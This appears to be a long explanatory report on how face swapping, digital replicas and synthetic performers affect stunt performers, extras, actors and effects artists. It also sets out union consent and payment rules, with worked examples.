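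But productions also use digital doubles in scenes that involve no danger. The beach scene in *Cliff Booth* only needed somebody to walk along the sand. A "photo double", who stands in for an actor in shots like this, is paid at least $270 a day. At that rate, using doubles for both actors, as Strange would have preferred, would have cost $540 a day plus expenses, so their pay cannot have been the reason for leaving them out. David Fincher presumably wanted the actors to be recognisable, and the new tools made that possible without either the actors or the doubles, so two small jobs were lost with no gain in safety.

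Bouciegues also told AFP that "the audience can still tell" when effects replace real action, and that this affects them subconsciously. Strange noticed nothing wrong with the effects in *Cliff Booth* but disliked knowing how Fincher had made it. If other viewers feel the same way, demand for stunt performers may depend more on what productions disclose than on what audiences can see.

### Action that nobody performs

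Blomkamp, who began his career in visual effects, went further in the same article, predicting that within six to twelve months AI could generate photorealistic footage, such as a high-speed crash, from a director's instructions. He thought productions would then "get rid of stunts", cameras and trips to the racetrack.

Blomkamp was wrong about how quickly productions would change. More than three years later, studios still hire stunt performers, and the 2026 contract sets their minimum pay until 2030. The technology has moved in the direction he described, but the generated building collapse in *The Eternaut* did not replace a stunt, and Doug Liman's AI-made feature still needed its cast.

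The 2026 contract discourages producers from replacing people with synthetic performers unless the synthetic performers bring "significant additional value", but it does not define that phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that producers justify synthetic performers by citing things that are too dangerous or physically impossible "even [for] a stunt performer". If a producer makes that argument, the union will ask why the producer can't use a digital replica of a member instead, since the member would have to consent and would get paid.

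That answer protects the union's members as a group better than it protects stunt performers. If the replica is a copy of the star, the star gets paid for a fall that a double would otherwise have done. The double benefits only if the producer uses a replica of the double, which a producer who needs a recognisable character has little reason to do. The union's position is more useful for non-descript work, because one stunt performer's replica would serve about as well as another's.

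### One fight scene in performer days

Suppose two stars fight each other while six attackers join in, and at the end one star's character goes over a balcony. Each star has a double, six non-descript performers play the attackers, and a specialist does the fall. The doubles rehearse for five days and film for four, the attackers rehearse for three and film for four, and the specialist rehearses for one and films for one. These numbers are invented and exclude the coordinator and the stars.

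| Method | Two doubles | Six attackers | Fall specialist | Total performer days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles hidden from the camera | 18 | 42 | 2 | 62 |
| Face swapping, doubles rehearse two more days | 22 | 42 | 2 | 66 |
| The same, but filming ends a day early | 20 | 36 | 2 | 58 |
| Face swapping, digital double does the fall | 22 | 42 | 0 | 64 |
| Face swapping, digital fall, three attackers added digitally | 22 | 21 | 0 | 43 |
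| Whole fight generated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Face swapping adds four days of work if the doubles need longer to learn a routine they will perform in full view. It could also shorten the shoot, because the crew no longer has to find angles that hide the doubles or film the same moves again with the stars. Losing one day of filming takes a day from each of eight people and brings the total below the original 62 days, so face swapping can cut stunt work without replacing anyone.

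The table understates what the specialist loses to the digital fall because it counts only the two days of work. Two days at the daily minimum pay $2,566. If the fall also earned a $5,000 adjustment for its danger, the adjustment would make up about two-thirds of the specialist's pay. The specialist loses both amounts, along with the residuals they would have earned.

Using three digital attackers, as in the case Bouciegues described, saves 21 performer days, or $26,943 at the minimum rate, before adjustments and benefit contributions. If an artist's day costs the production $600, the same money buys about 45 artist days, or three days for each of 15 shots. With older methods, a digital attacker touching other people in a fight would probably take longer than three days per shot, while a distant pedestrian might not. On these numbers, productions would replace performers in background action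 first, and those who exchange blows with the stars would be safer for longer.

The generated version in the last row may still need some performers. A production could film two performers acting out the fight for two days and use the footage as a guide. This would add four performer days, and the 2023 contract would cover them because it confirmed that performance capture is union work. Stunt performers would still lose 58 of the original 62 days.

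### What the employment figures can tell us

Stunt performers have had less work to compete for in Los Angeles, but so have other production workers. Duke University reports that production jobs of all kinds fell there by more than 35 per cent from October 2022 to February 2026. AI is only one possible cause. Strikes stopped much of the industry in 2023, and some work moved to places with lower costs or better tax credits.

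One way to separate AI's effect from the general decline is to split stunt work into two parts:

stunt days = filming days × stunt days per filming day

If studios make less, filming days fall and stunt days per filming day stay about the same. If AI replaces performers, stunt days per filming day fall too. Suppose filming days fell by 35 per cent and stunt days by 50 per cent. Stunt days per filming day would then be 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77 per cent of their earlier level. The drop in filming would not explain this 23 per cent fall. Some of it could still come from studios making fewer action films, so the comparison would have to be between similar productions.

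Counting the different kinds of stunt job separately would also help. Face swapping needs a double, while adding people digitally mostly threatens the work of non-descript performers. If non-descript work fell much faster than doubling work on similar productions, AI would be a more likely cause than a general slump.

SAG-AFTRA probably has much of the data needed to answer this question. According to the digest, producers must send the union production time reports that record stunt adjustments, as well as data on the employment of stunt performers. If the union published totals by type of job, stunt performers would have a much better idea of how worried to be.

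Pay rates are public, but they are a poor guide to earnings, which also depend on how many days a performer works. The daily minimum for performers rose by about 38 per cent, from $933 in July 2016 to $1,283 in July 2026, but a performer who worked half as many days would still earn less. The weekly flat-deal minimum for television coordinators rose by 54 per cent over the same period. This larger rise fits Bouciegues' prediction of smaller and more precise work, though the union could have won the increases for other reasons.

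People in the business have different reasons for what they tell interviewers. Bouciegues told AFP during a strike over AI that many colleagues were "freaked out and nervous". In August 2026 the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, introduced its interview with Peng Zhang, a stunt coordinator on *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*, by saying that the film's action was built around practical filmmaking. A studio promoting a film has good reason to emphasise the real stunts. Both accounts could be accurate, since a big Marvel film can afford a real fight and a cheaper production may not be able to.

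### Does it make the work safer?

In its members' magazine in summer 2022, SAG-AFTRA said that AI could "enhance the work performed by stunt performers", with possible safety benefits. It did not say how, but one obvious way is to let performers wear protective equipment. Joi Harris, a motorcycle racer, died in Vancouver in 2017 while doubling for Zazie Beetz on *Deadpool 2*, which Leitch directed. Harris was not wearing a helmet, because Beetz's character did not wear one in the scene. With a full head replacement, a rider can wear a helmet and artists can cover it with the star's bare head. The method existed in 2017, but it cost money and the production had to decide in advance to use it.

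Producers make the safety argument too. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) quotes Jon Erwin as saying that AI had helped keep the production of that historical film "safe" and "affordable". The two claims are hard to separate when one decision has both effects. Removing ten people from a battle scene prevents them from being injured in it, but they would probably have preferred to be hired and properly protected.

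It is less clear whether face swapping itself reduces injuries. A trained double should be less likely than a star to have an accident, but the double may take more risk overall. In the fight scene above, the two doubles work 22 days instead of 18, so their exposure would rise by 22 per cent if each day were equally dangerous. Longer takes in full view may also mean harder contact, because the camera can't always be placed to hide a punch that misses. But a director who no longer needs the star in the shot can film each stunt once, which would reduce the risk.

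Injury records could settle some of this. According to the digest, producers must send the union a report on any accident that leads to medical treatment, including the nature of the injury. There does not seem to be a published injury rate for stunt performers based on those reports. A useful rate would count injuries per performer day and separate productions that used face or head replacement from those that did not. A fall in total injuries would not show that the work had become safer, because the total would also fall if fewer people were working.

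### *Black Swan* and the credit for a double's work

Natalie Portman won the Oscar for best actress in February 2011 for playing a ballerina in *Black Swan*. Sarah Lane, a soloist with American Ballet Theatre, was her dance double, and in some shots the effects team put Portman's face on Lane's body. The following month Lane told Entertainment Weekly that only about 5 per cent of the full-body dance shots were of Portman. She said a producer had asked her to stop giving interviews until after the Oscars. She also objected to publicity suggesting that an actress could become a ballerina in about a year. The credits reportedly listed Lane for stunts, among other things, but not as Portman's dance double.

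The director, Darren Aronofsky, replied that the film's editor had counted 139 dance shots, 111 of Portman (80 per cent) and 28 of Lane. He said that Portman's share would be over 90 per cent if measured by time, and acknowledged that the film used face replacement in two longer and more complicated dance sequences.

Aronofsky counted every dance shot, including close-ups of Portman's face and arms, while Lane counted only full-body shots. If all 28 of Lane's shots showed the full body and made up 95 per cent of such shots, the film had about 29 of them, and Portman was in one or two. So both percentages could have been nearly right. Portman appeared in most of the dance shots, but Lane probably did the hardest dancing.

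The union's credit rules would not have settled this. Under the digest, a film with a cast of more than 50 has to name only 50 performers, and it does not have to say whom a stunt performer doubled for. A production could follow those rules without telling viewers whose body they had watched. Face replacement also makes doubles harder to spot, because a careful viewer might previously have noticed that the face was always hidden in the difficult shots.

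The makers of *Black Swan* had a reason to play down the double's work, since Oscar voters were judging Portman's performance. A new Oscar may encourage studios to publicise stunt work instead, because a studio that wants to win will have to tell voters who planned and performed the action. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Academy Establishes Stunt Design Award for 100th Oscars* (2025) announced an annual prize for stunt design, starting with films released in 2027. Screen Daily reported that the first ceremony to include it will be in 2028, and that Leitch led the campaign on behalf of the stunt community.

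The new Oscar for stunt design may still not go to the double. According to Showbiz Junkies' *Oscars Adds a Stunt Design Award Beginning in 2027*, Leitch told Men's Health in 2024 that "We want to celebrate the department", rather than pick out a performer as an acting award does. The Motion Picture Association describes the award more broadly, as honouring performers, choreographers, riggers and second-unit teams. The Academy will publish the rules on eligibility and voting in 2027. It will have to decide who can be named as a nominee, and perhaps whether a fight counts if digital doubles did part of it.

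An award for stunts would probably not help a dancer in Lane's position. Before filming starts, a dance double could instead negotiate a credit that names the role, such as "dance double for Natalie Portman". The credit would cost the production almost nothing, but a double with only one good offer has little power to insist on it.

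## What does it do to the work of actors, extras and effects artists?

Digital copies of faces tend to help famous actors, who get more offers than they have time to accept. The copies put unknown actors and extras at risk of losing work, because a producer can use one licensed or scanned face instead of hiring several people. So far, effects artists' tasks have changed more clearly than the number of their jobs.

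### Stars

A digital replica can let a star take on more paid work. During the 2023 actors' strike, SAG-AFTRA officials said that a replica could be used in one production while the actor was busy on another, or let the actor accept a job they would otherwise have had to refuse, according to NPR's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023).

Actors can also license their younger faces. Joey Wang, who became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* (1987) and retired in 2004, licensed her face as it looked in her twenties and thirties to a video game company in July 2026. Tang (2026) reports in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* that the three-year deal limits how the company can use her face, and that Chinese media put the fee at seven figures. The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, who is 62, has licensed his younger face for an AI production, according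 to The Standard's *Action without actors*. Ng argues that AI and live acting can coexist. But young actors may now have to compete for work with younger versions of much older actors.

Unlike Wang, who had no live roles to lose, stars who still act have a reason to hold back from licensing their faces. Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, told Tang that "the more you license, the fewer real roles you'll get".

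### One face in many roles

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences prefer the best singer and don't accept two average ones as a substitute. When singers could only perform live, the best could fill only so many halls, and others got the remaining bookings. Recordings removed that limit. Film did something similar for actors, but each new film still needed several weeks of the star's time, which a digital replica reduces.

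Suppose ten producers each need a lead actor. A working actor adds $1 million to a film's takings and costs $100,000, so the producer gains $900,000. A star adds more but has time for only two films, so eight working actors get leads. Now suppose the star also offers a replica of their face, to be swapped onto a double. The replica adds $4 million to a film's takings, and the double and the effects cost $1 million. A producer could pay the star up to $2.1 million (4 − 1 − 0.9) and still do at least as well as with a working actor. The star would probably accept such a fee, and the eight working actors would lose their leads, although some might find work as the star's double.

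If viewers dislike the replica and it adds only $1.9 million, a producer would pay nothing for it, and the eight keep their roles. The argument depends on how much a star is worth to an audience that knows the star wasn't there, and on how cheaply artists can replace a face for a whole film.

In 2023 Scientific American asked what would stop filmmakers from putting Tom Cruise in every shot of every action movie. There still seems to be no live-action film in which a star's swapped face carries an entire lead role that somebody else performed. The closest evidence comes from Chinese micro-dramas, which are phone series with dozens of episodes lasting a few minutes each. Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with a contract at a large production house, had not worked for weeks when a casting director offered her 500 yuan (about $70) to use her face in AI dramas for a year. Tang and The Standard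 report these prices:

| Whose face | Price |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | As little as 100 yuan |
| Bulk purchase for one drama, with permanent rights | 10,000 yuan for 50 faces |
| Unknown actor, one project | 500 to 1,500 yuan |
| Minor actor or influencer, one project | 3,000 to 5,000 yuan |
| Joey Wang, three years | Reportedly seven figures |

If Wang's fee was one million yuan, the lowest seven-figure sum, it was about 670 times Dai's offer for each year. That fits the superstar argument, but pay was already very unequal before AI. Dai says a few micro-drama actors used to earn 40,000 to 50,000 yuan a day while most got the bare minimum.

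A better test is whether producers now use fewer faces, and at the cheap end of the market they don't seem to. Faces there cost 200 yuan each, so producers have little reason to use fewer. Dai is losing work to generated performances with very cheap faces, and Wang's licence has little to do with it. Well-known actors aren't guaranteed work either. Dong Zijian admitted while accepting an award in June that he had no upcoming projects.

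The Standard reports that live-action short-drama shoots fell by 67 per cent in a year. Bookings of extras at Hengdian, China's largest studio complex, fell by 37 per cent, and fees for lesser-known actors fell by 40 per cent on average. The economist Song Qinghui blames a shrinking industry, and first-quarter box office takings fell by about half. That explains the decline in cinema well but not the decline in micro-drama work, because producers released about 128,000 micro-dramas in the same quarter, more than 95 per cent made with AI. Many of the AI dramas would not have been made if they had needed a cast, so the number of lost jobs is much smaller than the number of AI dramas.

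Actors' wages are only a small part of what producers save. A 60-episode micro-drama costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with actors and as little as 200,000 with AI. For some live-action projects, the producer Yang's company budgets 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the whole cast. Even if those actors worked for free, AI would still be far cheaper because it also removes most of the crew and weeks of filming.

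### Extras and the scanning truck

Alexandria Rubalcaba had worked for four weeks as an extra on the Disney+ series *WandaVision* when the crew sent her to a trailer. She and dozens of others took turns in front of a set of cameras for about 15 minutes each, making scared and surprised faces as instructed. Nobody told her whether or how the production would use the resulting digital replica. Rubalcaba, who earned the union rate of $187 a day, told NPR she had never given permission for the replica to appear in a scene. Disney did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

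Nicole Kreuzer had a similar experience on *The Mandalorian* in about 2018, according to Capital & Main's *Background Actors Say Fears of Being Replaced by AI*. She asked what the images were for, and a voice answered, "We can make you leap over buildings. We can make you fight." The crew had locked away the extras' phones to protect the production's secrets, so Kreuzer couldn't call her union. She hoped for weeks of work and thought refusing would end her chances. She agreed to the scan, earned $170 for the day and was never called again.

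Productions often change their plans, so this doesn't prove that the scan replaced her. John Piccarreto's account is more suggestive. In April 2023 a production assistant told him to have a scan or leave the set. Soon afterwards the production cut his 26-day job to six days and told him the timing was a coincidence. At $187 a day, he lost $3,740. Piccarreto said the production scanned about 200 actors. If they all lost 20 days, it saved about $748,000 in basic pay, which is a strong motive. To show that the scans replaced them, someone would need to find their replicas in scenes filmed on the cancelled days.

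The studios said in 2023 that they would use an extra's replica only on the project that had hired the extra. The strike settlement later that year added rules on consent and pay.

Digital copies let a production fill a crowd scene with few extras. NPR describes an Apple production that made a stadium crowd of about 26,000 from copies of 20 extras. Hiring 26,000 people at $187 each would have cost about $4.9 million a day, so no producer would have done it. The extras who lost work were the few hundred whom the production might otherwise have placed near the camera. Using fewer extras also means less work for other crew, such as make-up artists. About 50 of them, including Ellen Vieira, spent a week preparing extras for *Oppenheimer*.

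In 2023 an effects supervisor told *Scientific American* that it was hard to reuse a scan of an extra in nineteenth-century clothes for a scene that needed a space suit. Generative tools have since made it easier to change a scanned extra's costume. They can also invent a passer-by without scanning anyone, which may make the dispute over scans less important than whether productions need extras at all. In October 2025 the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting his own acting debut, argued that AI extras could save millions of dollars, according to *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026).

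Losing this work would also remove one way into the profession. Xing Tang, a newcomer working as an extra in Hengdian, is tempted to sell her likeness but worries about losing her bargaining power before audiences have seen her act.

### A new face on a finished performance

Face swapping also lets a producer remove an actor after filming. Chinese television has done this repeatedly, partly because, under the country's rules on scandal, one actor's conduct can keep everyone else's work off the air. According to Sixth Tone, the media regulator warned in 2014 that celebrities caught using drugs or prostitutes would lose all future work in its programmes.

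The older solution was to film again, as the producers of *Monster Hunt* did after police arrested its actor Ko Chen-tung over drugs. The producers of the drama *Win the World* planned to replace Fan Bingbing and Gao Yunxiang through refilming, re-recorded sound and "technological tools", at an estimated cost of 60 million yuan ($8.4 million), according to China Film Insider's *A Chinese Drama Is Digitally Erasing Its Scandal-Plagued Actors*.

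In 2020 the producers of *Love of Thousand Years* replaced an actress's face after police detained her for disturbing public order, according to New Lines Magazine's *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*. Global Times' *Chinese netizens call drama with AI-generated face a ‘disaster’* reports that one viewer compared the result to a horror film.

The work had become faster by 2025, when the makers of *Legend of the Female General* replaced Li Mingde after a court jailed him for damaging a car while drunk. Layar Hijau's *Legend of The Female General Uses AI to Replace Actor* (2025) puts the cost at more than 6 million yuan and the time at 72 hours. That cost is a tenth of the *Win the World* estimate, though the earlier job covered two stars and included refilming. The replacement actor was shorter than Li, so the new head didn't sit naturally on Li's neck, and viewers noticed.

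Saving a series by replacing an actor's face protects hundreds of people who did nothing wrong, but it also makes it easier to drop an actor over an accusation. Producers had more reason to wait for a verdict when removing an actor meant filming half a series again. Zhang Haowei finished filming *Love Has Fireworks* in July 2023, and allegations against him spread online the following year. The series came out in 2026 with another actor's face on his performance, although Zhang had already won in court, according to the entertainment site Tonboriday's *Zhang Haowei Scandal Led to Li Xinze AI Face Swap* (2026).

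Some swaps had nothing to do with a known scandal. The makers of one Chinese film replaced Xu Qing's face without her consent and left her name off the credits, according to the OECD's *Chinese Actress Xu Qing's Face Replaced by AI in Film Without Consent* (2022). The OECD's *Unauthorized AI Face-Swap Sparks Legal Fury in China* (2025) records a 2025 case in which a short drama put the star Dilraba Dilmurat's face on another actress without permission. This took away Dilmurat's control over the use of her face and hid the other actress's face in her own performance.

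Micro-drama producers also swap faces and voices to sell Chinese series in America and Europe, as Zhang describes in *How AI is helping Chinese short dramas storm the West*. The original actor then performs for both markets but becomes known in only one. Censorship can also be a motive. The mainland Chinese release of the Australian horror film *Together* gave one man in a gay couple a woman's face, according to Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025).

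There seems to be no documented case of a producer using a face swap to recast a role because of a scheduling clash. When Dwayne Johnson was busy during *Rampage*, the production put his face on a different body.

### Tilly Norwood and *Misaligned*

Producers who worry about scandal can also use a performer who doesn't exist. New Lines Magazine reports that Chinese viewers praised the AI actor Lili for this reason. But her makers created her with human stand-ins and post-production work, which is close to face replacement with an invented face and still requires a person to act.

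The AI "actor" Tilly Norwood goes further, because no human performs her. The London studio Particle6 made her in 2025 after working through 2,000 versions, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July 2026 the studio announced that she would star in *Misaligned*. The film is a comedy-drama in which a rogue bot persuades an AI with no body or childhood to abandon her guardrails, CFJC Today's *AI "Actor" Tilly Norwood Set To Star In First Feature Film* (2026) reports. It had no release date, director or human cast when it was announced, 10and5 noted.

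Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, compares Norwood to animation or puppetry and says that she "is not a replacement for a human being". That is a reasonable defence of *Misaligned*, where the character is an AI and the studio plans to employ traditional filmmakers. It is less convincing for the business as a whole, since van der Velden has also set up a talent studio for "hyperreal digital stars". The problem is clearer in the summer's Chinese hit *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, where an AI performer plays a young woman from a small town trying to make a living in a big city, a part that many young actresses could have played. The performer now has more than 500,000 followers.

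A production that uses a face swap pays the double for the day and the star a fee, but one with a fully synthetic lead pays neither. Swezey (2026) reports in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* that SAG-AFTRA therefore used its 2026 negotiations to propose a "Tilly tax", a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. According to Hannan, the Academy has also ruled that only acting demonstrably performed by humans can win an Oscar, which protects leading actors in prestige films but does little for extras.

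### Effects artists

When a trained network replaces a digital head, modellers, riggers and lighting artists have less to do. Artists still have to do the tracking, hairlines and repairs, and someone has to choose the training pictures. A compositor's job is therefore safer than a rigger's, at least on face replacements.

*The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews in the first half of 2025 with 15 artists who had Hollywood credits. Executives were predicting the end of rotoscoping, the slow work of tracing a figure's outline frame by frame. One artist said AI could do about 75 per cent of it, but a junior artist said, "I look at my day and I'm still rotoing." An artist who tested generative models for face replacement found that the character's face changed from shot to shot. Another said AI concept images created more work because artists then had to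 rebuild everything properly. Senior staff benefited most, since they could use AI to rule out a bad approach before assigning people to it.

The sample is small, and the interviews took place before video models such as LivingSwap, which are better at keeping a face consistent. The complaint about changing faces was also about general image generators, and the networks used on *Étoile*, each trained on one actor, had less of that problem.

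One software executive quoted in the study expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". If each project needed half as many artists, studios would have to make twice as many projects to keep everyone employed. American figures don't suggest such growth is about to happen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* counts 51,900 jobs in 2025, projects 51,800 in 2035, and warns that AI may reduce demand. The Bureau's previous projection was for a rise from 57,100 jobs in 2024 to 58,000 in 2034, according to Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026). The starting figure therefore fell by 9 per cent in a year, though revisions to the data may explain some of the fall. The occupation also includes people who make video games, and 63 per cent of its workers are self-employed.

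Median pay for effects artists was $102,030 in May 2025, 17.4 per cent more than in 2015 after inflation. The increase may reflect better pay, but a median also rises when the lowest-paid people lose their jobs. Adobe suggests this happened to film editors, whose numbers fell by 11.3 per cent in a year while their median pay rose by 6.3 per cent.

The wider industry was shrinking before AI could have had much effect. Jobs in American film and video production fell 36 per cent, from 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). The fall of more than 35 per cent published by Duke University appears to be this national figure. Hannan's article, published by Duke, gives a loss of more than a quarter for Los Angeles County alone.

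By October 2023, during the actors' strike, production had lost 85,000 jobs. Employment recovered to 232,800 by February 2024, then fell by another 47,600 over the next two years, after the strike had ended. AI may have contributed to that second fall, but other factors probably did too. The media scholars Miranda Banks and Kate Fortmueller argue that streaming had already weakened pay and job security before generative AI arrived, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script*.

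Some new jobs are appearing. Nearly 30 of the 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June 2026 involved AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, cited in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026). A rigger who has lost work might not qualify for these jobs.

### The crew union's response

IATSE, the union for film and stage crews, represents more than 170,000 people in the United States and Canada. Under its 2024 contract with the studios, no employee has to write AI prompts in a way that would displace a covered employee, according to TV Tech's *IATSE, Major Studios Reach Tentative Agreement on Wages, AI-Use*. TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract* reported that a council of set designers urged members to reject the deal because actors had won control over copies of themselves while designers had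 won nothing similar for their own work.

The clause does little for the artists who replace faces, because most of them work for outside effects companies and are not covered employees. IATSE has been organising effects workers at the studios themselves. Apple Studios' effects staff, including supervisors, coordinators and people who collect data on set, won their first contract in autumn 2026, with the same AI protections (Lang, 2026, *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*). On-set effects workers on several *Star Wars* productions joined the union in July (Ray, 2026, *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*).

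In October IATSE (2026) appointed Jillian Arnold, a video engineer who had led its AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks, as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Arnold says crews accept new tools but refuse to let companies use them to eliminate crew members' crafts. On 4 December IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study how AI affects entertainment jobs, working conditions and privacy. The partners have not yet published findings.

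IATSE will negotiate with the studios again in 2027. Hannan recommends that the union demand minimum staffing levels, like those screenwriters won in 2023. A minimum crew on set would not protect an artist at a company such as Wētā FX in New Zealand, and a studio could meet the requirement while sending its face replacement work abroad.

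## Whose consent does a production need, and for what?

On a union production in the United States, both the actor whose face is added and the double can refuse to be scanned. But if the shot is a planned stunt, they probably can't refuse the face replacement itself, because the union contract doesn't require consent wherever a producer is allowed to use a double. Consent matters more when the producer wants to use the face for something else, such as a rewritten scene or another film.

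Most of the rules come from the settlement of the 2023 actors' strike. They cover film, television and streaming, while adverts have their own contract. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) contains the full text, and a new agreement amended it in July 2026.

### Two kinds of replica

An employment-based digital replica is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made in connection with a job. Under the 2023 definition, the performer had to take part physically in making the copy, and it had to be made to show them in footage in which they did not perform. A scan of an actress made so that artists can put her face on a stunt double fits this definition.

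An independently created digital replica shows a recognisable performer playing a character in a film whose producer has not hired that performer for the role. For example, a producer might build a star's face from old films and put it on an unknown actor. The producer needs the star's written consent and has to negotiate a fee, unless the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers the use, as it may for satire or a historical drama. The definition excludes a replica that appears as the star rather than as a character, so a star who objected to one would have to rely on the law instead of the contract.

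For an employment-based replica, the producer needs one consent to make the copy and another to use it. The producer must give 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later. The performer has to sign or initial the consent separately, so a clause in the standard terms is not enough on its own. Time in the scanner counts as work time. If the performer has no other work that day, they normally get a full day's pay for the scan, or half a day's pay if the session lasts up to four hours and the producer scheduled it to suit them.

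Consent to use the replica must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. In its *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA told members that an arbitrator would read this as requiring a specific description. That is optimistic, since the producers presumably intended the word "reasonably" to have some effect.

If the replica appears in scenes that the performer would otherwise have acted in person, the producer pays for the days those scenes would have taken. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, using objective criteria. If an actor works one day at the minimum of $1,283 and the replica then appears in scenes that would have taken three more days, the actor gets another $3,849. Film residuals rise too, so in the earlier example of a cast sharing $1 million, this actor would get about $4,000 instead of $1,000.

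The payment rule has large exceptions. The producer owes nothing extra if the performer's fee already covered the days when a replica is used, or if the replica only changes a scene that the performer did act in. The contract's example is moving an actor filmed in the front seat of a car to the back seat. The best-paid actors also get no payment for days when a replica is used, because their contracts already buy out most such extras.

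### One jump from a roof

Suppose a script has Anna run across a roof and jump to the next building. The actress playing Anna films the run and a close-up after the landing. A stuntwoman does the jump in full view of the camera, and artists replace her face with the actress's.

If the effects company wants to scan the actress, she is entitled to notice and can refuse. Once the company has the scan, it probably doesn't need her permission to use it for the jump. The producer needs only one of three exceptions to the consent requirement. The first covers footage that "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", and the script has Anna jumping. The second covers adding visual effects, and the third applies "under any circumstance when dubbing or use of a double is permitted".

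She gets no extra pay for the jump, because she would never have done it in person. She could be paid extra only for the scan, but if the company scanned her during a normal working day, she would usually get nothing more.

For the stuntwoman, covering her face is a digital alteration, a change to a performance she has already recorded. A producer normally needs consent for that too, but the same exceptions apply. The production hired her to look like Anna, and the new face increases the resemblance. She would have a stronger case if artists turned her successful jump into a fatal fall, which she did not perform, but the producer could still argue that using a double was permitted.

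Scanning the stuntwoman's body is riskier for her than covering her face. A footnote to the 2023 terms exempts customary uses of digital technology in scenes where the performer is not recognisable, such as when they play a masked character. If artists put the actress's face on a digital copy of the stuntwoman's body, the audience will not recognise the stuntwoman. The producer could argue that none of the rules on using replicas apply to her, including those on reusing a replica in another film. The union could reply that studios had no custom of reusing scanned stunt performers in this way. The footnote does not affect her right to notice of the scan, so the best time for her to object is before the scan.

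### The older rules on doubles

The exception for doubles makes sense only alongside older rules on stunts. Under SAG-AFTRA's basic agreement (2014), a performer must consent before doing a stunt, and the consent covers only the stunt described at the time. A producer who breaches this rule must pay $900. If a roof jump becomes a jump through a window, the stuntwoman can refuse or renegotiate. The producer must also meet her reasonable requests for safety equipment.

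Hollywood actors' contracts typically allow a producer to use a double when a stunt is hazardous, when the actor is unavailable, or when the part needs a skill the actor lacks. These are also the main reasons for face replacement, so these terms cover most of the professional work described so far, including the riding in *The Hobbit*, the helicopter shot in *Rampage* and the ballet in *Étoile*.

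An actor could object that the older rules assumed a double whose face the audience never saw clearly. Agreeing to let someone else jump for Anna is different from agreeing to appear to have made the jump. On this view, the right to use a double does not include the right to put the actor's face on one. The producer could reply, with good reason, that the exception is part of the rules on digital replicas and would be pointless if it covered only ordinary doubles, who need no replica. The exception also seems to let the producer use the actress's replica instead of a double, so the stuntwoman could lose the job without the producer needing the actress's consent.

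Nude and sex scenes have their own consent rule. Under the 2014 agreement, a performer must consent in writing before appearing in one or being doubled in one. The 2023 terms keep that rule, so an actress can refuse to have her face put on a nude double. But if she agrees to a scene and later changes her mind, the producer may use a double for it, and she cannot withdraw consent for footage already shot. When actors accepted that compromise, the double was usually filmed from behind. With face replacement, the audience could see her face in a scene she had backed out of. Any double or digital version must still stay within the limits of what she first agreed to.

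Body doubles in these scenes get less protection than stunt doubles. They count as principal performers but have no right to residuals or a screen credit.

Neither the actor nor the double can veto the choice of the other, but the union has a say if a production uses a double of a different sex or race. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Stunt Doubling Equity* (March 2024), producers must now consult the union to find qualified doubles who look more like the actor. The union describes the practice it wants to end as including the use of computer-generated imagery to hide the substitution. This description weakens the argument that a double with a replaced face is not identifiable and so falls outside the fair-hiring rule.

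Here is how the rules apply to the roof jump and to other things the producer might want.

| What the producer wants | The actress | The stuntwoman |
|---|---|---|
| Film the jump | Can refuse to do it | Can refuse, and her consent covers only that jump |
| Make a scan | Can refuse, but may lose the job | Can refuse, but may lose the job |
| Put the actress's face on the double in the scripted jump | Probably cannot refuse | Probably cannot refuse |
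| Put the actress's face on a double in a nude scene | Can refuse unless she has already agreed to the scene | Can refuse to appear |
| Put the actress's replica in a newly written dialogue scene | Can refuse | Not involved |
| Use the scan in an unrelated film | Can refuse or name a price | The same, unless the footnote on unrecognisable performers applies |

### Other films, death and damages

The producer owns an employment-based replica. The union compares this to film clips, which a studio owns but cannot reuse without getting the performer's consent and paying them.

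To reuse a performer's likeness in a different film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate a separate fee, and cannot do either when first hiring the performer. Weta's reuse of Dwayne Johnson's head in *Rampage* would now need such an agreement. An exception applies to a planned set of films, such as a trilogy, if the producer identifies each film and describes the use. Even then, the consent is valid only if the later film also employs the performer or the performer has died.

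Performers scanned before the strike are in a weaker position. The union told members that the new terms would apply to any use from then on. But the text applies to performers hired after a start date in early 2024, so a studio could argue that it does not cover scans like the one Nicole Kreuzer had on *The Mandalorian* in about 2018. The union also maintains that older clauses granting a "simulated likeness" are void, but no arbitrator had ruled on this when it published the FAQs.

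Consent given in life continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer never consented, the producer must ask whoever legally represents the performer's rights, and may ask the union if that person cannot be found. The union says it would first check that the producer had tried all reasonable ways of finding them. Brandon Lee's family and Paul Walker's brothers were closely involved in finishing those films, but under these terms a producer with a signed consent would not have to ask the family. An actor who wants relatives to decide needs to put that in the contract.

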